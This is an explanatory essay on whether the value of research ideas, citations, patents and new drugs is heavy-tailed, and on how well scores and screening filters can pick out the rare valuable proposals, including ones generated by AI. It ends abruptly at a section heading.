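# Is the value of research ideas heavy-tailed, and how hard should AI-generated ideas be filtered?

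## What a heavy tail is, and where a filter acts on research ideas

Funding agencies, drug companies and university laboratories have always received more proposals than they could pay for, and they have ranked them on partial evidence. A proposal here means any written research idea that nobody has yet carried out. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can now write one in minutes and at little cost. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT and found that researchers exploring new directions often ask the model to propose what to investigate. But a laboratory that could run a hundred experiments a year can still run only about a hundred. If a model generates ten thousand proposals for it, its staff must discard 99% of them, using a judgement that costs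 far less than an experiment.

How strict that judgement should be depends on how much the proposals differ in value and how well the judgement predicts that value. If all proposals were worth about the same, choosing by lottery would be good enough. If a few account for most of the value, rejecting those few loses most of it, and a judgement that can't identify them is hardly better than a lottery.

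There is some evidence that the backlog of untested hypotheses is already growing. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, and about 41% said their own backlog had grown. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, so the sample may contain too many frequent users of AI. Codreanu also said in an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, so we can't tell from it how valuable the backlog is. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives an economic reason to expect the backlog to persist. The cost of one more hypothesis is approaching zero, while the cost of physical testing will probably stay where it is unless someone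 invests heavily in laboratories.

### Thin tails, lognormals and power laws

Some quantities, such as human height, cluster around a typical value. According to Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, most adults are about 180 cm tall, and the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. City sizes don't cluster this way, and the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

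In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are common enough that a few cases can make up much of the total. Height, by contrast, is thin-tailed. It roughly follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which the chance of a value falls extremely fast as it gets further from the mean. If men's heights have a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest 1% account for only about 1.1% of the total height. Two families of heavy-tailed distribution matter for research ideas.

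A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed. This distribution arises when many independent factors multiply. The value of a research idea is plausibly such a product, with factors like the importance of the problem, the chance that the method works, and the number of people who can use the result. The parameter σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, so moving up by one standard deviation multiplies the value by 2.7 when σ = 1 and by 7.4 when σ = 2. *Measuring social inequality with quantitative methodology* (2014) derives the lognormal's Lorenz curve, which gives the share of the total that belongs to the bottom p%. It follows that the top 1% has a share of Φ(σ − 2.326), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and 2.326 is the point that only 1% of that distribution exceeds.

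In a power law, the chance of exceeding x falls as x to the power −α. The number α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, which follows the power law exactly above some minimum value m. Its concentration takes two steps to work out:

- The fraction of cases above x is p = (x/m)^(−α).
- The fraction of the total value lying above x is (x/m)^(−(α−1)), provided α is greater than 1.

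Eliminating x/m gives the share of the top fraction p as p^(1−1/α). Here α is the tail index, but many authors, including Newman, use α for the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger than the tail index, so Newman's 2.5 corresponds to a tail index of 1.5.

| Distribution | Parameter | Share of the total held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (men's heights) | mean 180 cm, standard deviation 7 cm | 1.1% |
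| Lognormal | σ = 1 | 9% |
| Lognormal | σ = 2 | 37% |
| Pareto | α = 3 | 4.6% |
| Pareto | α = 1.5 | 21.5% |
| Pareto | α = 1.16 | 53% |

The last row is the "80/20 rule". The richest 20% hold 80% of the wealth when the tail index is about 1.16, by the formula in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025).

A lognormal can be more concentrated than a power law. The top 1% hold a much larger share of the total under a lognormal with σ = 2 than under a Pareto with α = 1.5. The order reverses further out, where the top one in a million hold about 0.3% of the lognormal total and 1% of the Pareto total. A laboratory choosing among a few thousand proposals never gets that far into the tail, so the size of σ or α matters more to it than the choice of family. This is fortunate, because data often cannot settle that choice. *Power laws in citation distributions* (Brzezinski, 2014)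 tested the power law on highly cited papers in 27 fields of science. Where the test did not reject it, most of the rival distributions usually fitted about as well.

Heavy tails also make averages unreliable. A power law with α of 1 or less has no finite mean, and one with α of 2 or less has no finite variance. Any real sample still has an average, but Newman explains that when there is no finite mean, an extremely large value occasionally makes that average enormous, so it is a poor guide to the next sample. At α = 1.5 the mean is finite, but sample averages converge to it slowly, so a laboratory's last twenty projects are weak evidence about the average value of its next twenty.

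The same mathematics makes it attractive to generate ideas in bulk. Newman shows that the expected largest of n draws from a power law grows as n^(1/α), where α is the tail index. Going from 100 proposals to 10,000 therefore makes the best one about 21 times as valuable at α = 1.5, and between four and five times as valuable at α = 3. By comparison, the tallest of 10,000 men is about 9 cm taller than the tallest of 100. Getting the full gain requires recognising the best proposal without error. Real scores contain errors, so the top-scoring proposal tends to be worse than its score, an effect known as the winner's curse.

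Many real ideas are worth nothing, whereas lognormal and Pareto values are always positive. The worthless ideas make the total value more concentrated, so a pool can be very unequal even when its successful ideas vary only modestly in value. Suppose nine proposals in ten are worthless and the values of the rest follow a lognormal with σ = 1. The top 1% of all proposals are then the top 10% of those that work, and they hold about 39% of the value, compared with 9% if all the proposals followed that lognormal.

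### From generation to adoption

An idea passes through several steps before it becomes useful. First, a person or a model generates candidate proposals. Each proposal then gets a score, which is any judgement used to rank proposals before their true value is known. The score can come from a person, a model or a quick test. The proposals with the best scores form a shortlist. Researchers execute the shortlist, which means they run the experiments and write up the results. Finally, other people adopt some of those results by building on them or using them in practice.

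*AIM* (2026), a paper on managing ideas in automated research, formulates the middle of this sequence as an optimisation problem. An idea x is a structured text with a title, a brief hypothesis and an experiment plan. An implementation process g turns it into a runnable solution g(x), and a fixed verifier measures the solution's performance. Each idea has a cost c(x) for implementation and verification, and the aim is to find the best-performing idea before the budget runs out. Implementation and verification use so much of the budget that testing every plausible idea is generally infeasible.

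Codreanu suggested to Gamble that a scoring framework might cover feasibility, novelty and expected value. These criteria can conflict, since one hypothesis may be easy to test but scientifically incremental, while another may be uncertain and costly but potentially worth far more. If the value of ideas is heavy-tailed, a score that rewards feasibility too strongly will tend to discard the proposals that account for most of the total value.

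Research ideas can be filtered before testing, using only the proposal, to decide which ones get tested. They can also be filtered after testing, using the results, to decide what people believe, publish and build on. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a system that does both. A generator produces plausible hypotheses using few resources, and an outer loop chooses which ones to run through the more resource-intensive experimenter. An inner loop then refines and re-validates each chosen hypothesis to limit Type I errors, or false positives.

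The boundary between generating ideas and filtering them is blurry. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) observes that selection begins during hypothesis generation, because every model call and every round of debate between models uses resources, so somebody has to decide when to stop. A system that drafts twenty ideas internally and prints only the one it ranks highest has already applied a filter with a 5% pass rate, and whoever reads the output knows nothing about the other nineteen.

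Filtering ideas before testing matters more when tests are slow or expensive. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate in mathematics or program search takes almost no time or money, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and check them all. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. *Scaling Science* (2026) lists several constraints on physical laboratories, including limited samples, limited instrument time, and reactions and cultures that can't be hurried. Research on AI falls somewhere in between, since its experiments are software but still use computing time. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) presents an automated executor that implements hundreds of model-generated ideas and runs them in parallel. Testing capacity can therefore grow in some fields, though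 even hundreds of runs cover only a small share of the ideas a model can propose.

### How to describe a filter's performance

The selection rate is the share of proposals that pass, so a harder filter has a lower rate. A false positive is a poor proposal that passes, and a false negative is a good one that the filter rejects. Suppose there are 10,000 proposals and capacity to test 100, which means a selection rate of 1%, and call the 100 most valuable proposals "good". Choosing 100 at random would select one good proposal on average. A filter that selects 30 good proposals does thirty times better, but still produces 70 false positives and 70 false negatives.

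A false positive wastes one test, but a false negative loses whatever the idea would have been worth, which under a heavy tail can exceed the value of the whole shortlist. False positives are also easier to detect, because running the experiment reveals them. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* cites a large expert review in which ideas from language models often looked convincing but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out. False negatives go uncounted unless someone tests a sample of the rejected ideas.

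The predictive validity of a score, written ρ, is the correlation between the score and the true value across all candidates. It is 1 when the score tracks value perfectly and 0 when the score is no better than chance. With heavy tails, it usually makes sense to correlate the score with the logarithm of value, because a few very large values dominate the calculation on the raw scale. For a power law with α of 2 or less, the true correlation on the raw scale is undefined because the variance is infinite.

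### Value, execution and recorded impact

Measuring ρ requires a measure of true value, but the available measures mix the value of an idea with the quality of its execution and its recorded impact. The value of an idea is what would follow if competent people carried it out well. The quality of execution is how well the people who took it up did so. Recorded impact is what can be counted afterwards, such as citations, patents or sales. A good idea can fail because of a bug in the code, and a mediocre one can collect citations because a famous laboratory published it. *AIM* assumes that each idea has exactly one implementation. This is convenient for a search algorithm, but two teams given the same proposal will seldom produce the same experiment.

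Ideas can be a good deal more equal in value than in recorded impact, which also depends on execution and luck. Suppose recorded impact is lognormal with σ = 2, so that the top 1% of projects hold 37% of it. Suppose too that impact is the product of the idea's value and an independent factor for execution and luck, each contributing half of the variance of log impact. The value of ideas then has σ = 1.41, and the top 1% of ideas hold about 18% of it. Under the same assumptions, even a perfect judge of ideas would reach a correlation of only 0.71 with log impact. If a reviewer's scores correlate at 0.3 with later citations, they may therefore correlate more strongly with the value of the ideas themselves.

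Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes detecting when a model is deceptive and forecasting the risks of future systems. Progress on many of its questions is hard to measure even after the work is done. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a filter applied before testing in this field. AI safety researchers rated model-written proposals from 1 to 5 on the text alone, because some proposals are far more important or tractable than others and a poor initial choice can waste a great deal of time.

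## Citations and patents: how unequal recorded research impact is

Citations and patents are the two largest records of what became of past research, so they are the obvious source of realistic values for σ and α. Citation counts measure how much attention a paper gets from other researchers, while patents often have a price. Both citation counts and patent prices depend on execution and luck as well as the value of the idea.

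### Citations to scientific papers

*How Popular is Your Paper?* (Redner, 1998) counted the citations that 783,339 papers from 1981 had received by June 1997. The average was 8.6, but about 47% had no citations and more than 80% had ten or fewer. 64 papers had more than 1,000, and the most cited had 8,907.

Few papers are very highly cited, so the top end of a histogram of citation counts is too noisy to fit. Redner therefore ranked the papers by citations and plotted citations against rank. Among the top 12,000 papers, citations fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.48, which gives a tail index of 1/0.48, or about 2.1. Redner, like most authors in this field, reports the density exponent (about 3.1), so the tail indices below are 1 lower than the published figures.

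If we add up the citations along Redner's fitted line, the top 1% of papers receive about 23% of the total. Under a Pareto distribution with the same tail index, they would receive only 9%. The power law describes only the most cited 1.5% of papers, and the many papers with few or no citations increase the top papers' share. We therefore can't estimate overall inequality well from the tail index without also knowing the distribution below the tail.

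Brzezinski later tested each field separately, using 2.2 million Scopus papers from 1998 to 2002 and counting each paper's citations over five years. The test rejected the power law in 13 of the 27 fields, including computer science, mathematics, medicine and economics. In the other 14, the tail index ranged from 2.24 for multidisciplinary journals to 3.69 for neuroscience. Nine of these estimates are below 3 and five are above it, and seven of the 14 are within one standard error of 3. The value 3 matters for choosing between a few thorough tests and many rough ones, which a later section covers. Even in fields where the test did not reject the power law, the power law usually applied to less than 1% of papers.

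Thelwall and Wilson (2014), in *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years*, narrowed the comparison further, to articles from a single subject and roughly a single year. They took up to 5,000 articles from 2004 in each of 20 subjects, with about ten years of citations, and fitted a power law, a lognormal and a "hooked" power law, which replaces x with x + B and so flattens out at low counts. When they fitted only the part of the tail that best suited the power law, all three usually did about equally well, and the tail index ranged from 1.2 in history to 3.1 in literature. When they included every article with at least one citation, the lognormal and the hooked power law both fitted better than the power law. The hooked power law was significantly better than the lognormal in nine subjects and significantly worse in three.

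The lognormal also fit citations to preprints well. Preprints are papers posted online before or instead of journal publication. Okamura (2021), in *Scientometric engineering*, sorted 1.6 million papers from the preprint server arXiv by citations and plotted the logarithms of the citation counts against the values that a normal distribution would produce, so that a lognormal would appear as a straight line. The line was nearly straight for all papers with at least one citation, except for roughly the top one in 100,000. The corresponding plot for a power law was straight only for about the top 2%. Okamura judged the fits by eye and by R², which is a lenient standard because sorted data almost always lie close to some line. Still, the lognormal fits far more of the papers with only two parameters.

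### How a lognormal can pass for a power law

When both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line, while a lognormal gets steadily steeper but looks straight over a limited range. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito (2018), in *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs*, demonstrated this with 150,000 simulated papers whose citations followed a lognormal with μ = 1.7 and σ = 1.1 (the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm). They fitted a power law to the papers with between 50 and 400 citations. It matched the simulated data over most of the top 1% and clearly failed only for about the 20 most cited papers.

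For a lognormal, the local tail index at a value z standard deviations above the median on the log scale is φ(z) / (σ(1 − Φ(z))), where σ is the standard deviation on that scale, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. In the simulated data this is about 2.2 at 50 citations and 3.8 at 400, so one lognormal can yield estimates on both sides of 3, depending on where the researcher sets the start of the tail. Much of the disagreement between published exponents could come from this choice, along with differences in field and in how long researchers counted citations.

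Rodríguez Navarro and Brito also report that in many fields, about 70% of papers have fewer citations than the mean. If citations are lognormal, the share below the mean is Φ(σ/2), so 70% implies a σ of about 1.05. Thelwall and Wilson found similar values by fitting lognormals, such as 1.01 in algebra, 1.15 in applied mathematics and 0.92 in biochemistry, though they warn that such estimates are imprecise.

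With σ = 1.05, the top 1% of papers in a field receive about 10% of its citations. Redner's figure of 23% is higher, probably in part because it pools fields with very different citation habits and covers 16 years. Brzezinski summarises an earlier study by Albarrán and Ruiz-Castillo of 3.9 million articles. On average, the top 2% of articles in each field followed a power law, and they received about 13.5% of the citations. This supports the lower figure, since a lognormal with σ = 1.05 would give the top 2% about 16%.

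### Patents and financial returns

Returns in money are much more unequal than citations. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compiled eight datasets on what innovations had earned. One covered 772 German inventions with patent applications from 1977. Their owners had paid DM 16,075 in fees to keep each patent in force for its full term, so the sample excluded patents abandoned as not worth the fees. Even so, the top 10% accounted for 88% of the total value. The top 10% of patent licences brought in 84% of the royalties at Harvard and about 92% at a group of six American research universities. For 1,053 venture capital investments in start-ups, the top 10%'s share was around 60%. New drugs, covered in the next section, were the least concentrated, at about half.

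In *Inventors and invention processes in Europe*, Giuri, Mariani and colleagues (2007) asked inventors for the lowest price at which the owner would have sold their patent on the day it was granted, given everything the inventor had learned since. Of 7,752 patents, about 68% were worth less than €1 million, while 7.2% were worth more than €10 million. These are estimates from memory, and inventors may overvalue their own work, particularly when it is worth almost nothing. *The Value of European Patents*, also based on a large survey, reports a mean value above €3 million and a median about a tenth of the mean. If values are lognormal, the ratio of mean to median is exp(σ²/2), so a ratio of ten implies that σ is about 2.15.

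Another method infers a patent's value from how long its owner keeps paying the annual renewal fee. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* summarises such estimates for patents from the 1950s to the 1970s. The top 10% of patents held 69% of the value in France, 56% in Britain and 47% in Germany. These shares are lower than those in the surveys, but the method may understate the value of the top patents. A renewal shows only that a patent is worth more than the fee, not how much more, so estimates for those patents depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

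The table puts these records on one scale. The last two columns give the σ that matches each reported figure and the top 1%'s share implied by that σ, assuming each distribution is lognormal.

| Record | Source | Share of the top 10% | σ | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations within one field | Rodríguez Navarro and Brito | 41% (calculated) | 1.05 | 10% |
| German patents, renewal method | *Apportioning Value* | 47% | 1.2 | 13% |
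| French patents, renewal method | *Apportioning Value* | 69% | 1.8 | 29% |
| Venture-backed start-ups | Scherer and colleagues | 59–62% | 1.5–1.6 | 21–23% |
| European patents, survey | *The Value of European Patents* | 81% (calculated) | 2.15 | 43% |
| Harvard patent licences | Scherer and colleagues | 84% | 2.3 | 48% |
| Full-term German patents, survey | Scherer and colleagues | 88% | 2.5 | 55% |
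| Royalties at six universities | Scherer and colleagues | about 92% | 2.7 | 64% |

Whether the distribution is lognormal or a power law matters more for money than for citations, because the measured tail indices for money are so low. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, found a tail index of around 0.7 for financial returns. In the survey by Giuri and colleagues, 16.8% of patents were worth more than €3 million and 7.2% were worth more than €10 million, which also implies a tail index of 0.70. If a power law with this index continued without limit, the average value of a patent would be infinite, and even a very large portfolio would not have a stable average.

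But a low tail index doesn't require a power law. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, tested three distributions on full-term German patents from 1977, and the lognormal fitted better than the Pareto. In a lognormal with σ = 2.5, the local tail index stays below 1 until roughly the top 2% of cases, so in a sample of 772 patents, only about 15 can help tell the two distributions apart. Silverberg and Verspagen agree that the distributions look lognormal overall and argue only that the far tail is fatter than a lognormal's. A lognormal always has a finite mean, so the infinite average is only a possibility the data cannot rule out, and I would not base a policy for choosing research on it.

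Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, conclude that a funding programme with many failures is not necessarily a bad one, because its value depends on a few large successes. They add that funding many projects still leaves a lot of variation in overall results. A laboratory could therefore choose its projects well for several years and still have no major success.

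### Citations are a weak guide to money

Silverberg and Verspagen also measured the tail index of patent citations and found values of 3 to 5, compared with 0.7 for returns. If citations rose as a fixed power of value, these indices would imply that a patent worth ten times as much as another gets only about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many citations.

The two rankings differ a great deal. *The Value of European Patents* compares the survey values with four indicators: citations received, references, claims, and the number of countries in which the owner applied for protection. Together they explain 2.7% of the variance in value, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16, and citations account for about half of that 2.7%. Adding country, technology and patent class raises the explained share to only 11.3%. A filter that predicted patent citations perfectly would therefore be a poor filter for private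 value, though financial value is also not the same as value to science or society.

A disruption index is meant to detect work that changes the direction of a field, but it can give obscure patents the highest score. The index is high when later patents cite an invention without also citing the earlier work it built on. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) finds that, among patents with the highest possible score on a widely used version of the index, 53% had received one citation and another 23% had received two. A patent can reach the maximum because the only later patent that cites it cites none of that earlier work. A model trained to predict this score would largely learn to pick out obscure patents.

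### Multiplied factors

Two mechanisms could produce such unequal records, and they have different implications for a filter. In the first, success requires many things to go right together. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, applied this idea to researchers in 1957. Redner recounts that Shockley studied the staff of Brookhaven National Laboratory and concluded that their publication rates followed a lognormal distribution. Shockley explained this by saying that publishing takes several abilities at once, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and writing the paper. With eight such abilities, a researcher who is 50% better than a colleague at each one publishes about 26 times as much, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6.

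Chatterjee (2014), in *Socio-economic inequalities*, explains why multiplied factors give a lognormal. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal. We can use this to estimate how much the factors must vary. If eight independent factors each have a standard deviation equivalent to a 50% difference, σ is 0.405 × √8, or about 1.15, which is close to the value for citations within a field. If the factors were perfectly correlated, so that strong projects were strong in every respect, σ would be 3.2. Modest differences in each factor can therefore account for the whole range in the table.

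If the value of research is a product of factors such as the importance of the problem and the soundness of the method, a good part of the inequality could exist before anyone runs an experiment, since both are properties of the proposal. This would also suggest that adding separate marks for novelty, feasibility and importance is a mistake. A proposal with no chance of working would be worth nothing, but a high mark for importance could still get it past a filter that adds the marks.

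The factors can also be events that happen after the choice. Scherer and colleagues simulated 100 companies that all started with a value of $1,000. Each month, every company grew by a random percentage with a mean of 1.03% and a standard deviation of 18.6%, which they took from real technology companies. No company was better than any other. After ten years, the top ten held 67% of the total value. In their sample of 110 real technology companies, the top 10% held 62% after nine to thirteen years on the stock market. Luck alone can produce as much inequality as there was among the real companies.

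Early leaders in the simulation also tended to stay ahead, although their growth in any month was independent of the past. Three of the four most valuable companies after ten years had been in the top 13 after four years. They had kept their early gains, but an observer would easily think that they were of superior quality or that their early success had caused their later success.

Luck explained less of the inequality among individual innovations. In a more detailed model, Scherer and colleagues simulated firms that competed to develop a product, entered the market at different times and lost sales to rivals and newer technology. When the profits available from different innovations were spread evenly between about $100 and $1,000 a year, the top 10% of innovations took only 23% to 27% of the total. When the available profits were highly unequal, that share reached 54% in one run but was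 much lower in others. None of these 20 runs came close to the concentration of real patents. The researchers infer that innovations differ greatly in potential from the start. I find this plausible, but the inference depends on how much randomness the model contains. The simpler simulation shows that enough randomness can generate almost any degree of inequality.

### Cumulative advantage

The other mechanism is cumulative advantage, in which success attracts more success. Researchers find papers through the reference lists of other papers, so a paper with many citations is easier to find and gets cited more. Chatterjee describes a model of this process by Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science. Each new paper cites older papers with a probability proportional to k + 1, where k is the older paper's current number of citations. Adding 1 makes it possible for uncited papers to be cited.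 The model produces a power-law distribution of citations with a tail index of 1 + 1/m, where m is the average number of citations per paper.

With Redner's average of 8.6, the model predicts a tail index of 1.12, a much heavier tail than the 2.1 Redner measured. If we replace k + 1 with k + c, the tail index becomes 1 + c/m, and c has to be about nine to match the data. A new paper then attracts attention as if it already had about nine citations. Existing citations therefore matter little for most papers, since more than 80% never got past ten, but they dominate for papers with hundreds.

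Thelwall and Wilson draw a similar lesson from the hooked power law. A pure power law would suggest that papers gain citations mainly because they already have them, which would be an argument against using citations to evaluate research. The hooked form is compatible with a mixture of existing citations and other influences, including the paper's merit. If both contribute, the citation counts of the most famous papers overstate their merit. However, the shape of a distribution is only weak evidence about its cause. Chatterjee notes that a purely multiplicative process, which normally produces a lognormal distribution, produces a power law if values cannot fall below some minimum.

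An experiment can separate quality from feedback much more directly, by repeating the same process several times from the same starting point. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, the Music Lab, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the other visitors to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

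Downloads were more unequal in the eight worlds than in the group without download counts, and the inequality grew when the website listed the songs in order of popularity. The most popular songs also differed between worlds. One song that ranked 26th in the group without download counts came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up at almost any rank.

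Since the songs were identical in every world, the extra inequality and the differences between worlds came from feedback and chance. These probably matter less in science than in music, because citing a paper takes more effort than downloading a song, and other researchers can check whether a result holds. Nobody can rerun the history of a scientific field to measure the difference. The experiment shows that recorded success can be very unequal even when quality differs much less, and that even a perfect judge of quality could not have predicted many of the winners.

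### From recorded impact back to ideas

A laboratory choosing among proposals needs to know how unequal they are before anyone carries them out, but citation and patent records begin after most failures have disappeared. Scherer and colleagues cite a study by Edwin Mansfield of research projects at 16 companies. On average, 57% of the projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an adequate return, so 27% succeeded overall. If the successes were as unequal as the European patents (σ = 2.15) and the failures were worth nothing, the top 1% of all projects would hold 64% of the value, whereas the top 1% of successes would hold 43%. Proposals from a language model may well include a larger share of failures than projects a company had already chosen to fund.

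Records can also be incomplete because recognition takes time. Okamura found that high-energy physics papers receive more than half of their citations to date within about three years of appearing on arXiv, compared with less than 30% for mathematics papers. Some papers go unnoticed for years before they suddenly attract attention. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito point out that some discoveries that later won Nobel Prizes were hard to publish and received few citations at first. A score tuned to predict citations over two or three years would count such work as a failure, more often in fields where citations accumulate slowly.

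Differences in execution have the opposite effect, because they can make equally good ideas look unequal. A little evidence suggests that the amount of work, at least, is not a major factor for patents. *The Determinants of the Private Value of Patented Inventions* (Gambardella, Harhoff and Verspagen, 2011) estimates that the elasticity of a patent's value with respect to months of labour is 0.04. Ten times as much labour would therefore be associated with only about 10% more value, a tiny difference when values range from thousands of euros to hundreds of millions. But this estimate doesn't measure the skill of the people doing the work, which could matter much more than their hours.

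Even perfect information about the present may not predict the outcome well. In the simulation of 100 identical companies, the correlation between a company's value after two years and its value after ten was only 0.20. A filter depends on the expected value of a proposal given what a judge could know at the time, and expected values are less spread out than outcomes. Stock prices give a partial measure of such expectations. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues estimated the value of American patents between 1926 and 2010 from how the owner's share price reacted to news of each patent. Patents with higher estimates tended to receive more citations later, so investors could foresee some of the differences between patents. But these inventions already existed and had been patented, so investors knew much more than the reader of a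 proposal does.

No study in this literature separates the value of ideas from execution and luck, so any estimate for proposals has to assume how much each contributes. If ideas account for half of the variance in log impact, σ falls from 1.05 to 0.74 for citations within a field and from 2.15 to 1.5 for European patents. Excluding proposals that would fail outright, the top 1% of ideas would then hold about 6% of the value measured by citations and about 21% measured by patents' financial value. If we include failures and assume that 27% of proposals would succeed, as in Mansfield's companies, those shares rise to about 15% and 39%.

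## Drug discovery: rare successes and the value of a predictive test

Drug development leaves a record of failures as well as successes, while citation and patent records leave out most failures. A company tests a new drug in people in three phases. Phase I is mainly a safety check, Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and Phase III is a large trial to confirm that it does. The company then asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to approve the drug. Before Phase I, the company has often picked the drug from thousands or even millions of compounds, using much cheaper tests on cells and animals.

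### How often drugs succeed and what they earn

About one in fifteen new drugs that enter Phase I reaches the market, according to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* Between 2014 and 2023, 47% of programmes got through Phase I, 28% of those got through Phase II and 55% of those got through Phase III. Of the drugs that companies then submitted to regulators, 92% reached the market. Multiplying these rates gives 6.7%. The often-quoted figure of 10% comes from a 2014 article that put the rate at 10.4%, according to Chancellor (2024).

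In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) found a higher average success rate of 14.3% at 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022. They divided each company's approvals by the number of active ingredients it had tested in people, so a drug that failed against one disease but won approval for another counts as a success.

In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) combined published estimates going back to 1963 and found that 80% to 91% of drugs entering trials had failed. They attribute 77% of the failures to biological causes such as toxicity or lack of effect, and the rest to commercial and other reasons. Several of the researchers belong to groups that campaign against animal testing, but their failure rates agree with the industry's own.

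Earnings are also very unequal among the drugs that succeed. In the data of Scherer and colleagues, the top 10% of new drugs earned about half of the total, which corresponds to a lognormal with σ = 1.28. A lognormal also fitted drug revenues well in the simulations in *Pharmaceutical portfolio strategy implications of base rate probability of launch* (2019), by the blogger atelfo. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* (2025) followed 190 drugs that the FDA approved between 2004 and 2011, and only 49% ever appeared among the 3,000 top sellers. The cancer drug pembrolizumab and the diabetes and obesity drugs based on semaglutide together earned about $47 billion in 2024, which is nearly 3% of worldwide drug sales by the figures in *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* (2025).

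With σ = 1.28, the top 1% of approved drugs account for about 15% of the value. If we include failed drugs and count their value as zero, the top 1% of all drugs entering trials account for about 42% of the value if 14.3% succeed, and about 59% if 6.7% do.

A high success rate is therefore not the same as a good filter. AbbVie had the lowest approval rate of the 18 companies, 8.1%, but also had Humira, an anti-inflammatory drug with nearly $200 billion in total sales.

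### Cheaper screening, more expensive drugs

The inflation-adjusted research and development cost per new drug doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a nearly hundredfold rise. Jack Scannell, who studies the drug industry, named this trend Eroom's Law, after Moore's Law with "Moore" spelled backwards. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* cites a cost of $2.56 billion per approved drug, including failures and the expense of tying up capital for years.

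Over the same period, most of the steps in finding a drug became far cheaper (Scannell and Bosley, 2016, *When Quality Beats Quantity*). During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. Automated screening has cut the cost of testing a library of compounds tenfold since the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing is more than a billion times faster than in the 1970s. If success depended mainly on how many candidates a company could test, new drugs should have become cheaper. Scannell and Bosley suspected that the tests had become worse at predicting what happens in patients, and they built a model to find out whether a modest decline in predictive accuracy could cancel out such large gains.

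### The model

In Scannell and Bosley's model, every candidate has a test score and a true clinical usefulness. Both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ, the test's predictive validity. A candidate enters trials if its score is above one threshold, and it succeeds if its usefulness is above another, r. Scannell and Bosley calculate what share of the candidates entering trials succeed.

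The threshold on the score depends on how many candidates the company can screen. If it wants one candidate for trials and can screen 100, it can require a score in the top 1%, or at least 2.32. If it can screen 1,000, it can require a score in the top 0.1%, or at least 3.09. Cheaper screening helps because the company can screen more candidates and so set a stricter threshold.

Among candidates with a score of y, usefulness has a mean of ρy and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), so the chance of success is 1 − Φ((r − ρy)/√(1 − ρ²)). Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good enough to succeed, so r is 3.09, and the company screens 10,000 candidates for each one it selects. The selected candidates have an average score of 3.96. If ρ is 0.4, their average usefulness is 1.58, and about 5% of them succeed.

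If the company screens ten times as many candidates, the average score rises to 4.48, but the average usefulness rises only to 1.79, and about 8% succeed. If it instead improves the test so that ρ is 0.5, the average score stays at 3.96, but the average usefulness rises to 1.98, and about 10% succeed. The table gives the results for other values of ρ.

| ρ | Success rate, screening 10,000 per selection | Success rate, screening 100,000 per selection |
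|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.4 | 5% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 78% |

Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they examined, changing ρ by 0.1 had a larger effect than changing the number of candidates screened tenfold. Extra screening adds 24 percentage points to the success rate when ρ is 0.8, but almost nothing when ρ is 0.2, because most of the additional high scores are then errors. It therefore makes sense to improve a poor test before using it on more candidates.

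They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 in ρ too small to matter or to measure, while everyone notices a tenfold cut in cost. A manager who can measure only cost will tend to choose the cheaper test.

### Using several tests

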